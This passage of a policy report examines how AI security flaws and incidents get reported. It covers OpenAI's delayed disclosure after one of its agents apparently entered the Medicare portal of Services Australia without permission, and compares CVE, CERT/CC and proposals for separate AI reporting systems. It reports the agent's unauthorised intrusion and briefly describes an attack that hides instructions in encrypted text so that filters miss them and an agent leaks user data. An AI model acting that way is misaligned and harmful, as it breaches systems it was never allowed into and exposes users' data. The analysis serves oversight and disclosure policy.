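EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The two dates are compatible because the break-in happened before dawn in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. By 24 September, Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

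The delay had three parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently hadn't identified the breach, which it later found in a review of billions of past agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. The government took about nine more days to tell its own senior officials, so OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of the delay.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public about a "security vulnerability", and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's page for such reports, *Report a cyber security system risk*, tells people not to use it for cyber-attacks and sends them to a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate. Somebody had already exploited the portal's vulnerability, so OpenAI should have reported the vulnerability and separately notified the agency of an intrusion, by telephone if necessary.

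Breach notification laws usually bind the organisation that holds the data, on the assumption that it will be the first to know. In this case the intruder's developer, OpenAI, knew weeks before the victim, Services Australia. If a rule had required OpenAI to notify the victim within 72 hours of identifying the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days. That would require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens.

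None of the laws in the first table would clearly have required a prompt notice, even if the portal had been in Paris or Sacramento. The breach killed or injured nobody, so it doesn't fit most of SB 53's categories, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. It may not fit any of the AI Act's four outcomes either, and it is unclear whether the act's duties cover an internal model at all. The closest match is the European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline, but the code is voluntary.

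Australia may fill the gap with domestic law. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that an auditor had separately recommended that Services Australia receive timely notice when other organisations' data breaches involve Medicare numbers, and that the privacy regulator said this might need new legislation. That recommendation wouldn't have covered the portal, where OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. A law designed for this kind of case would require an AI developer to tell the owner of any system its agent enters without permission, even if the agent takes no personal data.

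## Shared channels or a separate AI system

OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an unsuitable inbox, and nobody noticed it for more than a day. One way to prevent such mistakes is to build a separate system for AI problems, with its own staff, identifiers and rules. Another is to use the existing security channels and improve them.

The argument for using the existing channels depends on four claims:

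- A separate system would cost more than the extra problems it caught would justify.
- Security specialists can understand flaws in AI.
- The security channels have enough money and staff, and are stable enough to rely on.
- AI incident programmes lose nothing they need when they hand a case over.

If any of these is false, the security channels will leave a gap that somebody else has to fill.

### The case for starting again

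*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". The paper considers only incidents that attackers cause, so the biased hiring model is outside its scope. It rejects AI incident databases as well as CVE, because a form like the OECD's collects information about the victim and the harm but not about the attacker. Sean McGregor, a co-author, founded the AI Incident Database.

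The paper lists seven differences between AI security and ordinary software security, and proposes a remedy for each. Most of the remedies wouldn't need a separate system:

| Difference | Proposed remedy | Could an existing channel do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their models and data secret | Reproduce the flaw on a public model | Yes, if a trusted body checks the copy |
| Most models share the same known weaknesses | Record which ones attackers use | Yes, as CISA does for CVEs |
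| Any query can be a new attack, so there may be far more incidents | Collect reports that software can process | Only with much more automation |
| Many flaws have no reliable fix | Share harmful inputs in batches | Not at present |
| The cause may be data, weights or code | Record exact versions and a bill of materials | Yes |
| One model has many uses | Record the system's intended and actual use | Yes, with extra fields |
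| A thief can copy a model's file or imitate the model by querying it | Establish which method the thief used | Yes, probably more easily than an AI-only body could |

The harm an AI flaw can do depends on how the system is used. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. A CVE Record identifies the product but usually includes little about how each customer uses it.

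The proposal to share harmful inputs in batches is the best reason for building a separate AI system. Companies would collect prompts that had made their models misbehave and release them together, which would give developers time to prepare and new training material. Coordinated disclosure handles one case at a time, so CERT/CC can't negotiate a disclosure date for each of 10,000 harmful prompts the way it can for one hidden sentence.

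However, the paper supports a weaker conclusion than "doomed to fail". It gives good reasons to think the old processes would miss important information if left unchanged. But many of its remedies are changes to those processes, and Bieringer and colleagues later write that it "remains undetermined" whether gradual adaptation could work.

The paper proposes an independent body that would receive the reports, check that a flaw reproduced on a public model matches the original, and keep the affected company's name secret. Regular audits would help people trust the body. The paper doesn't say who would pay for it.

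### A parallel process, or a better security process?

Cattell and colleagues propose a process that would run alongside coordinated vulnerability disclosure and copy much of it. A reporter would submit examples of a model's inputs and outputs and explain how they conflict with its model card. The supplier would first check whether the examples support the complaint, and then whether the card allows the behaviour. If the supplier rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the supplier's confidential test data. Accepted flaws would go on a new list called Common Flaws and Exposures, and software would rerun the examples periodically to check whether later versions of the model had brought the flaws back.

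This would give people who complain about a biased hiring model somewhere to appeal, which CVE doesn't. But it depends on suppliers writing detailed model cards. The paper describes Meta's card for Llama 2 as extensive and Mistral's as too sparse for the process to work.

Lauren McIlvenny, whose institute at Carnegie Mellon runs CERT/CC, would rather bring AI and security together. Carnegie Mellon University quotes her as wanting AI researchers to come into security, "learn what they can and change it where it needs to be changed". She says industrial control systems and cloud computing merged with security in a similar way. Her institute would gain work and influence from this approach, but it also has more experience coordinating disclosure than almost anyone else.

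The security company Palo Alto Networks also favours building on what exists. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that this is the fastest way to get new AI standards accepted and used. One of the company's employees co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, so its staff don't all agree.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should run the reporting process. Their positions are otherwise close, since McIlvenny expects security practice to change and Cattell and colleagues borrow most of their process from it.

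### Would a separate system cost more than it caught?

A new body would have to hire staff, write forms, find contacts at hundreds of suppliers and persuade people to trust it. Critics of Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software bugs, have made this argument. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and suppliers have built up decades of trust with CERT/CC, and that the Treasury has no such relationships. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give the existing channels more resources. Both were talking about bugs that AI finds in other software, but a new body for flaws in AI products would start with the same disadvantages.

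The main objection to a shared system is that it may be cheap because it leaves out many problems. Piao and colleagues found that few AI companies accept discrimination, toxic content or misinformation as vulnerability reports, so closing the AI databases would save money partly by leaving these problems unrecorded.

But this is an argument only for a body that covers what the security channels leave out. A database of unfair hiring decisions would duplicate nothing in CVE, while a second numbering system for prompt injection flaws would duplicate a lot, as AVID already does when it gives new numbers to existing CVEs. The claim about cost is therefore probably right for exploitable flaws and wrong for most other harms, though nobody seems to have measured the costs or the benefits.

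### Can security specialists understand AI flaws?

Security specialists have handled some AI flaws for years. In 2019, researchers found a way to get malicious files past an AI malware detector made by Cylance. The flaw never got a CVE ID, but CERT published a vulnerability note about it. Cattell and colleagues cite the case to show how poorly AI fits the CVE system. CERT's note also shows that a coordinator can warn the public about an AI flaw that has no CVE ID.

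A separate AI team could also misunderstand reports. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described an attack that hides instructions in encrypted text. The filters that check an AI agent's input can't read the text, but the agent decrypts it and trusts the result. An attacker could use this to get the user's name, rough location and all the prompts in the conversation. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, quotes the researchers as saying that nobody needs to fix this in the model, because the controls that would limit the attack are in the software around it. The newsletter warns that a company will misfile such reports if it sends everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to a model-safety team.

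Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a timetable, and hadn't answered two follow-ups by the time Adversa published on 20 August. Neither a separate AI reporting system nor CISA could have forced xAI to answer, but if CISA had taken the case and contacted xAI on 3 June, it could have published from 18 July under its 45-day rule.

A harder objection is that disclosure was designed for products with a supplier, a version number and a patch, and AI flaws often lack at least one of these. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, has the same problem because a flawed standard has no patch. In August it published a draft disclosure process for flaws in the standards themselves. The process handles reports differently depending on how finished the standard is, since browsers may already follow a finished one. The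 draft is too new to show whether the process works, but it suggests that people can adapt disclosure to unusual cases.

Bias is different because an analyst has to make non-technical judgments about whether a sample of job applicants is fair, which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. CERT/CC could hire statisticians and employment lawyers, but it would then be running a separate AI service under its own name. Security specialists can therefore learn to handle attacks on AI, but they have no particular advantage with harms that involve no attacker.

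### Do the channels have the money and staff?

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government funding for running CVE was about to expire. CISA extended the funding, but in August Energy Central's *Don't worry about the CVE Program* noted that it was certain only until March 2026. Bieringer and colleagues cite this episode as a reason not to put AI reporting under a national government body.

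The CVE Program survived that date and published more records in 2026 than ever, but CISA doesn't appear to have announced permanent funding. In September 2025, CISA said that CVE needs continuing government investment and that it was considering ways to diversify the program's funding. CISA also wants to stay in charge, as is clear from the title of a blog post by Andersen, one of its senior officials, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*.

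The CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that people involved in CVE set up after the scare, wants the programme to be more independent. The foundation's *Improving CVE* calls the CVE ID the keystone of a system that includes the NVD, CVSS and the EU's vulnerability database. If so, having several databases gives less protection than it seems to, because most of them would work less well if CVE stopped issuing IDs. An AI database that relied on CVE IDs for its links would have the same problem.

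ENISA launched the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025 and became a Root in the CVE Program that November. As a Root, it can recruit and oversee CNAs within its remit. Having a second public body with its own budget makes the programme less dependent on the US government. But ENISA still uses the same CVE list and shared infrastructure, so it couldn't simply take over if US funding stopped suddenly.

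CVE is also incomplete by design. In guidance for federal agencies dated 25 August 2026, CISA wrote that "the CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", as *Policy Pulse* reports. CISA said that leaving out some vulnerabilities, such as flaws in the unique set-up of one web service or badly configured login systems, helps keep the system usable. It told agencies to fix such flaws anyway.

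Neither example is about AI, so this does not show that AI needs a separate system, though supporters of one could quote it as an admission of failure. Nobody has built a second CVE for badly configured websites, and people report those flaws to whoever runs the site. If one bank gives its AI assistant access to the wrong files, the report should likewise go to the bank, and a public identifier would help nobody else.

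The NVD is in worse condition. The Commerce Department's Inspector General found significant operational and governance failures there, according to ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants NIST to coordinate better with other agencies, modernise the database's infrastructure and win back the security community's trust.

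On 12 August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and it took comments until 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that NIST asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an "AI-driven environment". That phrase could cover flaws in AI products, but much of the request seems to be about AI as a tool. CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age* quotes NIST on the growing importance of "machine-consumable security data". An NVD that AI agents could read more easily might still have no field for recording which model an AI assistant uses.

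NIST had asked about only one part of the CVE ecosystem, but the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, called for structural changes to rebuild all of it in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek. The broader scope makes sense because a better NVD can't make up for CVE Records that are missing or name the wrong product. NIST doesn't appear to have announced what it will do with the comments.

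The claim about capacity is the weakest of the four. CERT/CC already has too few analysts for ordinary bugs, and an AI flaw can take hundreds of attempts to confirm. Luta Security argues that a disclosure programme can't function if it can't process the reports it receives.

But a new AI body would also have to process reports, and it would compete for the same few people who understand both security and machine learning. The existing AI programmes aren't obviously more stable. The AI Incident Database and AVID both belong to nonprofits, and AVID's rebuilt database still has no new vulnerability records. At least for exploitable flaws, the money for a new organisation would probably do more good paying for AI analysts at CERT/CC.

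### The AI-ISAC that hasn't opened

In an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), organisations, usually from one industry, warn each other about threats. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to the National Cyber Director's office, Homeland Security and a Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards. The plan also told agencies to use existing ways of sharing vulnerabilities, so it didn't propose replacing CVE.

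In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described progress on the centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By December, there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

The government has set up other bodies in the meantime. Gold Eagle started in July. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA has the closest working relationships with many of those operators, but a month later it was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that its absence could make the work harder (Geller, 2026, *As the White House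 touts its AI task force*).

EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, in which criminals use AI as a tool. These reports would not necessarily cover flaws in an organization's own AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot.

An AI-ISAC would also overlap with the voluntary sharing described in CISA's January 2025 playbook, which explains how partners can report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems and what CISA will do with the information (CISA, 2025). The new centre would be worth having if companies told each other things they wouldn't tell the government or the public. But it would do little for the researcher with the hidden sentence, who isn't a member, or for a job applicant rejected because of a biased model.

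### What a handover can lose

AI programmes risk losing the cases they hand over unless they keep a copy. CERT/CC may decline a report, and if the AI programme has already closed its own file, the report will disappear from both systems.

Coordinators and AI incident programmes also need different information from the same case. Once a supplier has fixed a flaw, a coordinator learns little from further attacks that used it. An AI incident programme can learn from those attacks which methods attackers prefer, which Bieringer and colleagues think is the main thing AI security reporting should find out. The programme also needs to know what the system was for and how people were actually using it, which a coordinator may never ask about.

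Forwarding a report can also break a promise of confidentiality. The Department of Homeland Security has a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure. The council it replaced gave members some protection from liability, but the new charter doesn't, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. If an AI programme has promised a hospital anonymity, it shouldn't forward the hospital's report to a body that can't make the same promise.

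A company may also refuse to let an outside coordinator see its model. In that case, Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the cause of the flaw and demonstrating the flaw on a public model. For instance, if a certain string makes a private model reproduce its training data, a tester could try to get the same result from an open one. Other developers could then check their own models without seeing the first company's. This works only if the tester has found the real cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be impossible.

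### Three designs

In a full merger, the AI programmes would close, and bodies such as CERT/CC and the CVE Program would take all reports. With separate systems, an AI body would have its own identifiers and coordinators, and would link its records to CVE. With a single shared intake, trained staff would read each report and send it to security coordinators, an AI team or both. Each team would publish its own records.

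| | Full merger | Separate systems with links | One intake, specialist handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor for bias, bad advice and other harms with no attacker | Good, if reporters find the right system | Good, if staff sort the reports correctly |
| Cost | Lowest | Highest, because both systems check many of the same reports | In between |
| Confidentiality | One set of rules, but one large store of secrets to steal | Each body keeps its own promises, but links can expose victims | The intake sees everything, so it should delete reports after delivery |
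| If one body fails | Everything stops | The other continues, but the links go out of date | The specialists continue, if they also take reports directly |

Suppose people report 1,000 AI problems a year, 600 of them exploitable flaws, and a first check takes half an hour. A merged system would spend 500 hours on checks but would probably do nothing about most of the 400 problems that aren't exploitable flaws. With separate systems, cautious reporters might send all 600 exploitable flaws to both, which would mean 1,600 checks and 800 hours. A single intake would make 1,000 checks, plus another 100 if it sent one report in ten to the wrong team. That would take 550 hours, and every report would reach someone who could use it.

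Separate systems offer less protection against the failure of one body if their risks are related, and they may well be. MITRE runs both the CVE list and an AI incident-sharing scheme, so trouble at MITRE could damage both. If the risks were unrelated and each system had a 5% chance of collapsing in a given year, the chance of losing both would be only 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least one would be almost 10%. Losing one would leave the other with broken links.

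Separate systems won't necessarily link their records. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws in June 2025 and found links to CVE or the NVD in only four.

One intake with specialist handling is the best of the three designs, and FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC and its AI team is already a small version of it. FLARE-AI lacks the trained staff, though. It suggests recipients automatically and leaves the choice to the reporter. CERT/CC and the AI databases should also keep their own forms, so that people can still report if the intake loses its contract or is broken into.

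The AI databases should also stay independent of the intake and keep copies of each other's public records. They cover harms that security bodies have no duty to record, and a government that funded the whole system might prefer not to publish some of those harms. Sharing harmful prompts in batches would need its own operator under any of the three designs. This sharing could start as a small trial among a few AI companies before the rest is settled.
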